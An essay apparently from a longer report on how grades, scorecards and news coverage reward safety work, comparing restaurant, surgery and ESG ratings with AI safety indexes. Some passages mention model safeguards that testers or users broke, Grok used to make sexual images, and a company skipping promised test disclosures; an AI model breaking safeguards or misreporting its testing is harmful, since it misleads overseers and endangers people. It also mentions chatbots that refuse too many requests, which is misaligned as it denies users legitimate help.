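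Where customers see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst-scoring restaurants reduced it by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to earn a second warning. Diners can see a grade card in a restaurant's window, but a bank choosing a chatbot has no equivalent unless someone shows its purchasing manager the safety grade.

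### When grades vary by chance

Holmstrom's model predicts that observers will give less weight to a noisy score, which reduces the reward for improving it. Florida's housing market provides a direct test, because the state grades its schools and parents pay more to live near good ones. In *What's in a Grade?*, Figlio and Lucas (2004) compared repeated sales of the same homes and found that the grades affected prices even after controlling for test scores and the other information that went into the grades. But the grades also depended heavily on chance, and their effect on prices faded over time.

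This fits the first half of the prediction, that people discount noisy grades. It doesn't show that schools then made less effort, since the study measured house prices, not teaching.

Home buyers do not always recognise noise in school results. Until 2007, markers in England could re-examine the tests of pupils who had narrowly missed a target and raise their marks to a pass. By chance, some schools got more lenient markers than others. Maryland Today's *Home Prices Rose, Gentrification Surged Near Schools With Inflated Test Scores* reports a long-lasting rise in house prices near the schools with inflated results. Florida's buyers may have reacted differently because they could see a school's grade fluctuate from year to year, whereas English buyers could not tell which schools had lenient markers.

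Graders can also introduce noise. In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Ho judged New York's restaurant grades, which began in July 2010, to be unreliable because inspectors differed so much from one another. The system also distorted how the city used its inspectors. An AI company's grade may likewise depend on who assigns it, and a new scorecard has too short a record for readers to learn how much of a grade is luck.

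### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

Heart surgery provides the clearest evidence that grades can distort the work they measure. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The two states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital would not look bad merely for treating difficult cases.

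*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why a surgeon might still prefer healthy patients when published death rates are adjusted for risk. A surgeon can see signs of danger that are missing from the state's data, so the adjustment is incomplete. A poor surgeon also looks almost as good as an excellent one when the cases are easy. Because the rates are often based on few operations, one or two unlucky deaths can put a competent surgeon at the bottom of the list.

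In Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear model, a risk-averse company dislikes noisy grading but works just as hard, because it cannot change the amount of noise. But a surgeon can reduce the noise by declining the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the published rates had led them to accept only healthier candidates for a bypass.

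Dranove and colleagues used records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, covering about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, and judged how ill patients were before treatment by their hospital spending and days in hospital in the previous year. By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole did not, which suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients from much the same pool.

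The probability that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. All of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, which open a blocked artery without bypassing it. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks became more common. Their death rate also rose in one version of the analysis, but not in another. Hospital spending went up for both groups.

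Earlier researchers had declared the same programme a success because death rates among bypass patients had fallen. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result when they looked only at patients who had the operation, finding that the share who died within a year fell by about 1 percentage point. They attributed the fall to surgeons operating on healthier people. The published measure improved even though the patients whom surgeons turned away did worse.

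The study also found a benefit. A larger share of the most seriously ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a stand-in for high quality. This is consistent with the published rates helping such patients find better care. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the rates did more harm than good, at least in the first few years. The main weakness of their study is that only two states published such rates, so something else that happened in both could have caused the pattern. A comparison with three neighbouring states alone gave similar results for sicker patients' health, though the increase in spending was no longer significant. Better surgeons might also have gained patients over a longer period than the study covered.

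AI companies can choose their cases in similar ways. A company that expects poor results in one language can publish tests in another, or skip a test whose outcome it can't predict. Turning away work did harm in heart surgery, but an AI company that refuses to sell a model for a dangerous use may be doing what the graders hoped for. The parallel with surgery is closest when a company avoids a test and releases the model anyway.

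### Good ratings and bad ones

Companies may respond differently to bad grades than to good ones. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings that help investors choose "socially responsible" companies. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most strongly, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Poorly rated companies did improve their environmental performance more than others. This counts against the idea that companies ignore imperfect public grades. Any such comparison has to account for companies often improving after an unusually bad year even if nobody rates them.

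A later study suggests that being rated may matter as much as the rating itself. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) compared the toxic emissions, in pounds per year, of companies that the ratings firm KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004 with those of companies that remained unrated. Companies responded to being rated whatever their rating was, according to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*. If the same holds for AI, a scorecard could improve a company's conduct even if it ranked that company wrongly, provided the company could not improve its grade by publishing more documents instead.

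Praise can lead companies to do less of what they were praised for. Two professors at Brigham Young University examined how 379 companies responded to some of KLD's first ratings in the 1990s. Companies rated highly for philanthropy then cut their charitable giving by 25%, according to the university's business school (BYU Marriott, 2022). The professors' explanation is that a company may not welcome a good rating if what it measures conflicts with the values of the time. An AI company might react in the same way if its customers took a high safety grade to mean that its chatbot refuses too many requests. In that case, more accurate credit would reduce the company's investment in safety.

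Blame doesn't always lead to improvement either. *Board reform versus profits* cites research finding that business schools ranked poorly by a magazine tried to discredit the rankings instead of improving. Law school administrators responded similarly. These findings are hard to reconcile with Chatterji and Toffel's findings on polluters unless the cost of improving matters, as Chatterji and Toffel predicted. A factory may be able to cut its emissions cheaply, but a school can't quickly hire a better faculty.

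### Sharing a reputation

In the cases so far, each organisation got its own grade. But the public sometimes judges an industry as a whole, so one company's good work benefits its competitors. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes for its members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

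King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the environmental improvement of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with that of other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly, which suggests that a shared code and pressure from fellow members were not enough. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can defeat even a powerful self-regulation programme and that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

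Suppose 100 equal companies share one reputation, and one of them spends $1 million on cleaner plants. The industry's better image brings in $10 million, but the company that paid gets only $100,000 of it. It would do better to join the programme, spend nothing and share the benefit of the other companies' work. Membership is much easier to see than pollution control, so the programme can give credit to companies that have done little to earn it.

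One weakness of the comparison is that companies chose whether to join. Those with the most to hide may have been the most eager to sign up, and they might have improved even more slowly outside the programme. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that chemical companies as a whole were becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the same article, the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. That reply fits the study's conclusion, since the original programme had lacked outside checks, among other things.

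Franchises have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Posted grade cards improved hygiene scores significantly even where such incentives existed.

Like the Responsible Care codes, safety frameworks are promises that companies write themselves. If the public knows only that every leading AI company has a framework, a company gains little by following its own more strictly. But AI has far fewer leading companies than the chemical industry. If five equal companies shared the reputation in the example above, the one that spent $1 million would get back $2 million. The public also knows some AI companies by name, which was probably less true of most chemical manufacturers.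 Free riding should therefore be a smaller problem in AI, though it could still affect work that outsiders can't attribute to any one company.

### How people read silence

According to the unravelling argument, a company cannot gain by hiding a bad result, because buyers will assume the worst. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and could either reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. The informed player gained if the guess was high, while the guesser gained by being accurate.

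Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, although they would have revealed almost everything if both players had reasoned as the theory assumes. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, so they guessed too high. The players who withheld information had accurate beliefs, on average, about how guessers would behave, so they seem to have withheld it strategically rather than out of confusion. Guessers kept guessing too high unless they received repeated feedback.

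This is direct evidence for concealment, though from a game with small stakes. An AI company's readers include journalists and officials, who may be more suspicious than laboratory volunteers. But volunteers can get feedback within minutes, while a company's customers may never find out what it left out of a system card. People may therefore wrongly trust silent companies for longer outside the laboratory, which would also prolong the disclosure penalty.

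In the Los Angeles cities that let restaurant owners choose whether to display their inspection grades, restaurants with an A earned 3.3% more revenue than before grade cards were introduced, but those with a B or a C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suspected that owners with poor grades kept their cards out of the window and that customers assumed the inspector hadn't come yet, which is the situation in Dye's model.

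Silence can also be a sign of high quality. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary letter grades in 2011, and inspectors asked restaurant managers whether they wanted one. *Incomplete Disclosure* reports that the better restaurants in the A range tended to stay silent, while the weaker As and the better Bs disclosed their grades. The paper's explanation is that the best restaurants felt no need to prove themselves and that staying silent set them apart from those that did. Anyone who assumed the worst about every silent restaurant would therefore have misjudged some of the cleanest kitchens in the county. It is doubtful that any AI company has a secure enough reputation to benefit from silence in this way, since outsiders can check so little by other means.

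### Counting failures

All of these studies depended on something researchers could count. About a third of the elderly heart attack patients died within a year, so with 1.8 million patients, even a small change in care could show up in the death rate. Polluters' emissions are measured in pounds, and Los Angeles inspectors made about 75,000 visits in 2003 alone.

The lessons from restaurants and hospitals carry over fairly well to safety work on frequent AI failures, such as chatbots answering harmful requests, because a grader can send thousands of these requests and count how many the chatbot answers. The lessons are less useful for severe accidents. Suppose such accidents happened twice a year across the industry and public grading cut the rate to one. Even if every accident were independent of the others, researchers would need about 12 years of records before the change and 12 years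 after it to have an even chance of a statistically significant result. Economists still disagree about whether restaurant grade cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles, which had between 309 and 431 such admissions a year.

Causes are also harder to establish in AI than in surgery. When a patient dies after a bypass, the records show which hospital and surgeon were involved, and the dispute is about how ill the patient was. Several companies may share responsibility for a harm involving AI, so it may be unclear whose grade should be lowered.

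Graders of AI companies have to rely mostly on policies, tests and procedures, much as hygiene inspectors rely on food temperatures and clean utensils. But the inspectors' checklist was based on long public health practice, and researchers could compare its results with hospital records. No such record exists yet for the worst AI accidents, so a company could raise its grade for years and nobody could tell whether the risk had fallen.

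## Whether safety scorecards agree with one another

There is no record of severe AI accidents to check safety scorecards against, so the main way to test them is to compare them with one another. If two scorecards rank the same companies in different orders, either they measure different things or at least one credits the wrong company.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, scores nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. The current harms domain covers results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), privacy, known incidents and military use. The other four domains are safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and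 accountability, and information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 by reading system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and interviews with executives. They also sent every company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Seven outside experts on AI research and policy, all volunteers, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains closest to their own fields, using the same standards for every company. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

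Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The other six companies scored 1.32 or less, and three of them failed.

The domains count equally, so an indicator has more weight when its domain has fewer indicators. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an existential safety indicator counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

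The Future of Life Institute says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. In other words, it is trying to supply the public credit and blame that the market might not provide.

### Other scorecards of companies

Other graders cover fewer topics in more detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Most have little to do with safety, and some cover how much water a company used to train its model, how it pays the people who produce its training data, or which businesses are its largest customers. Even the safety indicators measure disclosure rather than quality, so a company can earn a point by describing its defences against model theft, however weak they are. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

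SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades only safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them for SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for addressing it moderately well and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency across companies. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54%.

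SaferAI used every public document it could find for its first edition, in 2024. It later dropped system cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them and might gain an unfair advantage. A company therefore gets no credit for a good practice unless it promises that practice in its framework.

A simpler comparison checks whether the AI companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks have done so. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve that had and six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). This pass-or-fail check puts Anthropic and xAI in the same group, although SaferAI scores Anthropic's framework more than twice as high as xAI's. It also makes Mistral look worse than DeepSeek, which has no framework either but never promised one.

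AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored companies on areas such as planning for dangerous abilities and sharing information about risks. Stein-Perlman (2025) covered seven companies, including Microsoft. The site was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its scores omit more than a year of changes.

### Tests of how models behave

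A buyer can't tell from a company scorecard how a particular model will behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* calls the Index more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products. In 2026 several organisations published rankings based on how models behave.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the safeguards on four models. The safeguards held on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but failed on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Index also has Anthropic and OpenAI in its top two places, but it gives Google DeepMind more than three times xAI's score.

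EuroSafeAI and the security company F5 rank OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4 in opposite orders. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) ranks 17 models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding social harm. Its preliminary results put GPT-5.5 third, a point ahead of GPT-5.4. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), GPT-5.5 entered well down the list with a score of 65, far below the best GPT-5.4 model. OpenAI could cite EuroSafeAI's list as evidence that its models are getting safer, and a critic could cite F5's to dispute that.

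Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 11 to 18 points lower in one edition of F5's list than in the previous one. These are open models, which anyone can download, and a downloaded model does not change by itself. It is therefore more likely that the test became harder or changed in some other way than that the models got worse.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model earns credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would win. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the maker's own service, but runs open models without the separate safety filters that a careful business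 might add. This is a reasonable test of the model, since a determined attacker would also run it without those filters, but it may underrate a well-protected product that a business builds on an open model.

A day later, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. The models' results differed widely, and open models did worst. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both score low on the AI Safety Index, release open models, so this result is at least consistent with the index.

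### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if both put the companies in the same order, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table compares the July 2026 AI Safety Index with the 2025 Transparency Index, which share eight companies, and adds SaferAI's scores for the five of those companies it also covers.

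| Company | Safety Index score | Safety Index place among the eight | Transparency Index place among the eight | Difference, squared | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | not scored | – | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 5 | 6 | 1 | no framework |
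| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 4 | 9 | no framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 7 | 1 | no framework |

To calculate the correlation, take the difference between each company's two places, square it and add up the squares. Here the total is 18. With n companies, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)).

With eight companies this gives 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79, which looks like strong agreement.

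Most of that agreement comes from both scorecards ranking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other five companies. Among those five, the squared rank differences add up to 16 and the correlation drops to 1 − 96/120, or 0.2. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at least that well about 39% of the time. The scorecards therefore agree on which companies lead, but barely on how to rank the rest.

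SaferAI's ranking of its five companies has a correlation of 0.9 with the Safety Index, because only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Its correlation with the Transparency Index is 0.7. SaferAI assessed the frameworks companies had in 2025, so the fairer comparison is with the December 2025 Safety Index. Meta ranked below xAI in that edition, and the correlation with it is also 0.7.

These results suggest that the reward for safety work depends on where a company starts in the rankings. A company in the lower group that improves a little may not rise, or may rise in one ranking and fall in another. In the tournament model, errors this large weaken the incentive most for companies that are nearly tied. A company that improved enough to join the leaders would probably get credit on every scorecard.

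### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies, including KLD, whose ratings featured in the studies of polluters and corporate giving. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was only 0.54.

The study splits the disagreement into three causes. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of it, meaning that agencies judged the same topic in different ways, as when one used staff turnover and another used lawsuits to assess how a company treats its workers. Differences in scope accounted for 38%, meaning that agencies rated different topics, as when one included lobbying and another didn't. Differences in how much weight agencies gave each topic accounted for only 6%. The three economists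 also found that an agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence its ratings on particular topics.

AI scorecards cover too few companies for a statistical split of this kind, but some of their disagreements have identifiable causes.

Much of the difference over DeepSeek, which contributes half of the total of 18 in the table, comes from the two scorecards covering different things. The Transparency Index gives a company one point for releasing its model for anyone to download and another for describing the model's design in detail. The Safety Index scores companies on whether they stop customers from retraining their models to remove safeguards, which is hard to do once people can download the models. Releasing a model can therefore raise a company's Transparency Index score while lowering its Safety Index score.

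Scope also affects whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. Stelling and colleagues explain that other graders count safety research and system cards, whereas SaferAI counts only the promises in a company's framework. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a disaster might happen, and Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

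Graders who use the same indicators can still disagree because they score them differently. The Safety Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. Yet the Index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−, while SaferAI had scored Meta's higher. Both companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments, which may explain some of the difference. SaferAI's scores for the two were also very close. It uses 65 criteria, and lowering the score on one criterion of average weight from 50% to 25% lowers the overall score by about 0.4 points, so two or three such judgements could have reversed the order.

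When companies score very differently across categories, the weight given to each category can affect their ranking. In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks. For planning, Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. If these were the only two categories and counted equally, Anthropic would lead with 24.5%, followed by Google DeepMind with 19.5% and OpenAI with 16%. Google DeepMind would come first if planning counted for 80% of the total, and last if it counted for 20%.

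The AI Safety Index is less sensitive to weights, at least at the top of the ranking. Anthropic's letter grade equals or beats OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's equals or beats Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's beats Meta's. Changing the domain weights could bring some of these companies closer together but would hardly change their order. The leaders may be better in every domain, or reviewers who think well of a company may grade it generously throughout, as the ESG agencies seemed to do.

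### Whether xAI and Meta really changed

A company's rank can also change between editions of the same scorecard. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI dropped from fourth to seventh on the AI Safety Index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

| Edition | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (seven companies) | 1.23, fourth | 1.06, fifth |
| December 2025 (eight companies) | 1.17, fourth | 1.10, sixth |
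| July 2026 (nine companies) | 0.65, seventh | 1.32, fourth |

The December ranks from fourth to eighth place meant very little, because only 0.19 points separated them in the scores the Future of Life Institute published that month. If one of four reviewers lowers a company's grade in a domain from a D to an F, the domain average falls by 0.25 and the company's overall score by about 0.04. One such change against xAI and one in Meta's favour would have swapped them.

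Meta also rose two places, to fourth, in July. Its score went up by 0.22, less than the difference between a D and a D+. It would have finished fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the scores of xAI and Z.ai, the two companies just above it, both fell. The reviewers saw some improvement, such as a more detailed safety framework and more testing, but a newspaper report of a two-place climb would have made the change sound larger than it was.

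The drop of 0.52 in xAI's score is too large to attribute to one or two reviewers. However, DeepSeek's score moved just as much, rising from 0.37 in July 2025 to about 1 in December and then falling to 0.47. DeepSeek had no published safety framework at the time of any of these editions, and it seems unlikely that its conduct improved and then worsened so much within a year. Changes in evidence or grading alone can probably move a score by half a point.

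In the year after July 2025, the Future of Life Institute lowered xAI's grades in four domains. Governance fell from a C− to an F, information sharing from a C+ to a D, current harms from a D+ to an F, and safety frameworks from a D+ to a D. Converted into points, governance and information sharing account for about two-thirds of the losses. xAI's risk assessment grade improved from an F to a D−.

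A company's own answers also matter most in these domains. In 2026, for the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey. Returning the survey is one of the information sharing indicators, and three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, the survey's main subject. Some of xAI's fall may therefore be due to the missing survey, and its grade could have dropped even if its whistleblowing policy had not changed since the year before.

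The fall in the current harms grade is more likely to reflect real conduct, because reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute had also just added indicators for major incidents and military use, which gave such events more influence on the grade and may have affected the size of the drop.

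The Transparency Index is also hard to compare across years because its indicators change. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, after Wan and colleagues rewrote many of them. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The new indicators may explain part of that reversal.

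Rounding can make a grade appear to change when it hasn't. The scorecard in the July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C for a score of 2.28, with an arrow showing a fall from C+, but the report's results section gives the same score a C+. A reporter could accurately quote either grade, but only the C would suggest a decline.

### Objections to the graders

Critics can object that scorecards reward documents rather than safety. SaferAI accepts that a company with strong private practices and a thin framework may score below one with weak practices and a thorough framework. It also assumes that companies will keep their promises, even though xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after promising in its framework to share test results. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should document the practices being graded, and that a low score means the framework, as written, probably describes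 inadequate risk management. That is a good defence of the scores as grades for frameworks, but it doesn't help a customer who reads them as grades for safety.

The Future of Life Institute responds by choosing indicators on which outsiders can see meaningful differences, and by including benchmark results and known incidents alongside policies. But on its website, the institute also tells companies how they can improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Among other things, it advises the lowest-ranked companies to publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Both would be useful, but a company could write them without spending more time testing its models. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes this risk when visible and hidden work compete for the same staff.

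Another objection is that answering the Index's survey may itself raise a company's grade. The five companies that returned it in 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five on the Index. In the December 2025 edition, five of the eight companies had replied, according to Fortune (2025). Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, and the ranking is consistent with either explanation. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply, so the survey could easily have decided the order of those two. Wan and colleagues similarly found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored higher. Anthropic did not prepare one and still came first among the eight companies in the table, so a company can do well without cooperating if it has already published a great deal.

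The institute sends every company the same survey and says it uses the same search methods and standards of evidence for all of them. It also gives reviewers an account of Chinese regulation so that they don't mark Chinese companies down merely for following a different system. These steps make the search for evidence fairer, but they can't make up for answers that a company refuses to give.

The Future of Life Institute, one of the graders, also campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. On one indicator, it gives companies credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Its reviewers include the heads of two advocacy groups. One of them, the AI researcher David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

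Grading every company more harshly would not change their order, but the reviewers' priorities may favour some companies over others. The existential safety domain is the obvious place to look for this. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains produces the same ranking, except that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai. A reader who thinks fears about human extinction are exaggerated would therefore rank the companies in nearly the same order.

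The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential. This may help them grade frankly, but it prevents outsiders from calculating how much the reviewers disagree, which would be the most direct measure of noise in the Index.

Graders other than campaigners can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's ranking. SaferAI discloses this, and publishes its reasoning for each score so that readers can check it. Kevin Klyman, one of the leading researchers on the Transparency Index, started a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. A colleague reviewed Klyman's work independently. Artificial Analysis drew up the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models.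 Companies with a stake in the results could influence which risks a scorecard covers, though none of these ties shows that a grade is wrong.

### Graders who share their evidence

Agreement between safety scorecards is limited evidence that they are right, because they share sources. If the graders worked independently, random errors would rarely lead them to the same wrong answer. But the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence on frameworks, as well as AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and all the company scorecards depend heavily on documents that the companies wrote. If all the graders read Birch's polished policy and none could see Alder's testing, they would all reach the same wrong conclusion.

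Tests of models' behaviour are a better check because the tester collects the evidence directly. They support the leading positions of Anthropic and OpenAI, except for F5's low score for GPT-5.5. They give less support to Google DeepMind's clear lead over xAI, since both companies' models failed FAR.AI's test. But a chatbot's answers can't show how much hidden safety work a company does, and the scorecards have no independent evidence of that work to compare.

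## How news coverage assigns credit and blame

Few people read scorecards or system cards, so most of what the public knows about AI companies' safety work probably comes from the news. Researchers have examined which companies, risks and speakers appear in AI coverage and how positive its tone is, but none of these studies measures whether articles describe companies' safety practices accurately. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare what reporters wrote about a company's testing with the testing it did, and outsiders seldom know what that testing was.

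### Which companies and risks make the news

The largest recent counts come from CARMA, a commercial media-monitoring firm. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) covers 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets published in 2025. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Sanchis (2026) repeated the count for CARMA in *Perceptions of AI*, using 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. OpenAI's share was almost unchanged at 21%, but Anthropic's had risen to 17%, just ahead of Google's 16%.

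Sanchis attributes the jump to Anthropic's public clashes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI, and concludes that its "good guy" positioning had finally helped it. In 2025, the same positioning had given Anthropic no substantial advantage in the tone of its coverage, according to CARMA. Anthropic's safety work probably didn't quadruple in a year, but the clashes gave reporters an event to cover, which years of safety statements had not. Share of coverage also includes hostile articles, so it is a better measure of fame than of credit.

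xAI drew blame after a visible failure. Its share of news coverage rose from 4% to 6%, with a noticeably higher proportion of negative articles, which Sanchis links to controversies over its chatbot Grok, regulation and Elon Musk. The AI Safety Index also lowered xAI's grade in 2026, partly because of Grok. The lower grade is only weak evidence that the press was right, because the Index's reviewers relied on published reports of the same events.

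Coverage of companies' safety efforts is mostly about promises and tests. Among articles on what makes AI governance credible, Sanchis found that 47% were about safety commitments and 39% about testing. Only 9% were about audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and 5% about transparency reports. Many of the articles on commitments asked whether leading developers were keeping them. Checking this is useful, but it misses good work that a company never promised to do.

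Different newspapers can also mean different things by "safety". Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37% covered economic, social or environmental harm, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered unsafe or failing AI systems. When covering unsafe or failing systems, left-leaning American outlets wrote about weaknesses such as chatbot safeguards that users could easily break, while right-leaning ones concentrated on human extinction and loss of control. A company that strengthened its safeguards might therefore get credit only from readers of left-leaning outlets. Allaham and colleagues classified the articles with the language model GPT-4o, and could not include most of those behind paywalls.

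AI news has become less positive. CARMA's analysts rated 57% of articles as positive in 2025 and 47% in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. Danish coverage had a similar balance in 2025. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive and 21% as negative. These averages are weak evidence about incentives because they do not show whether reporters treat careful companies better than careless ones.

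Much of the commentary in AI news comes from companies. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from early 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. In Sanchis's 2026 sample, chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the leading commentators, academics 14%, and campaign groups and think tanks 3%. Most publishers of safety scorecards are nonprofits or academics, so they have much less of a voice in the news than the companies they grade.

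*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published in the year to June 2022. The coverage was cautious overall, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. The articles predate ChatGPT and may not reflect current coverage, though nothing suggests that companies have since become more critical of their own products.

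Newspapers also sometimes blame something broader than a single company. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal both blamed generative AI's ethical problems on society-level causes more often than on individuals. Such stories may be fair, but they do little to show readers which companies are careful.

A few journalists look for hidden safety work. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) compared the companies' statements with a rough estimate of how many people they employ in safety roles. Olson suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Headcount is an imperfect measure because an engineer with another job title may spend half the week on safety, but a company can't raise it by publishing a longer policy.

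### The blackmail test

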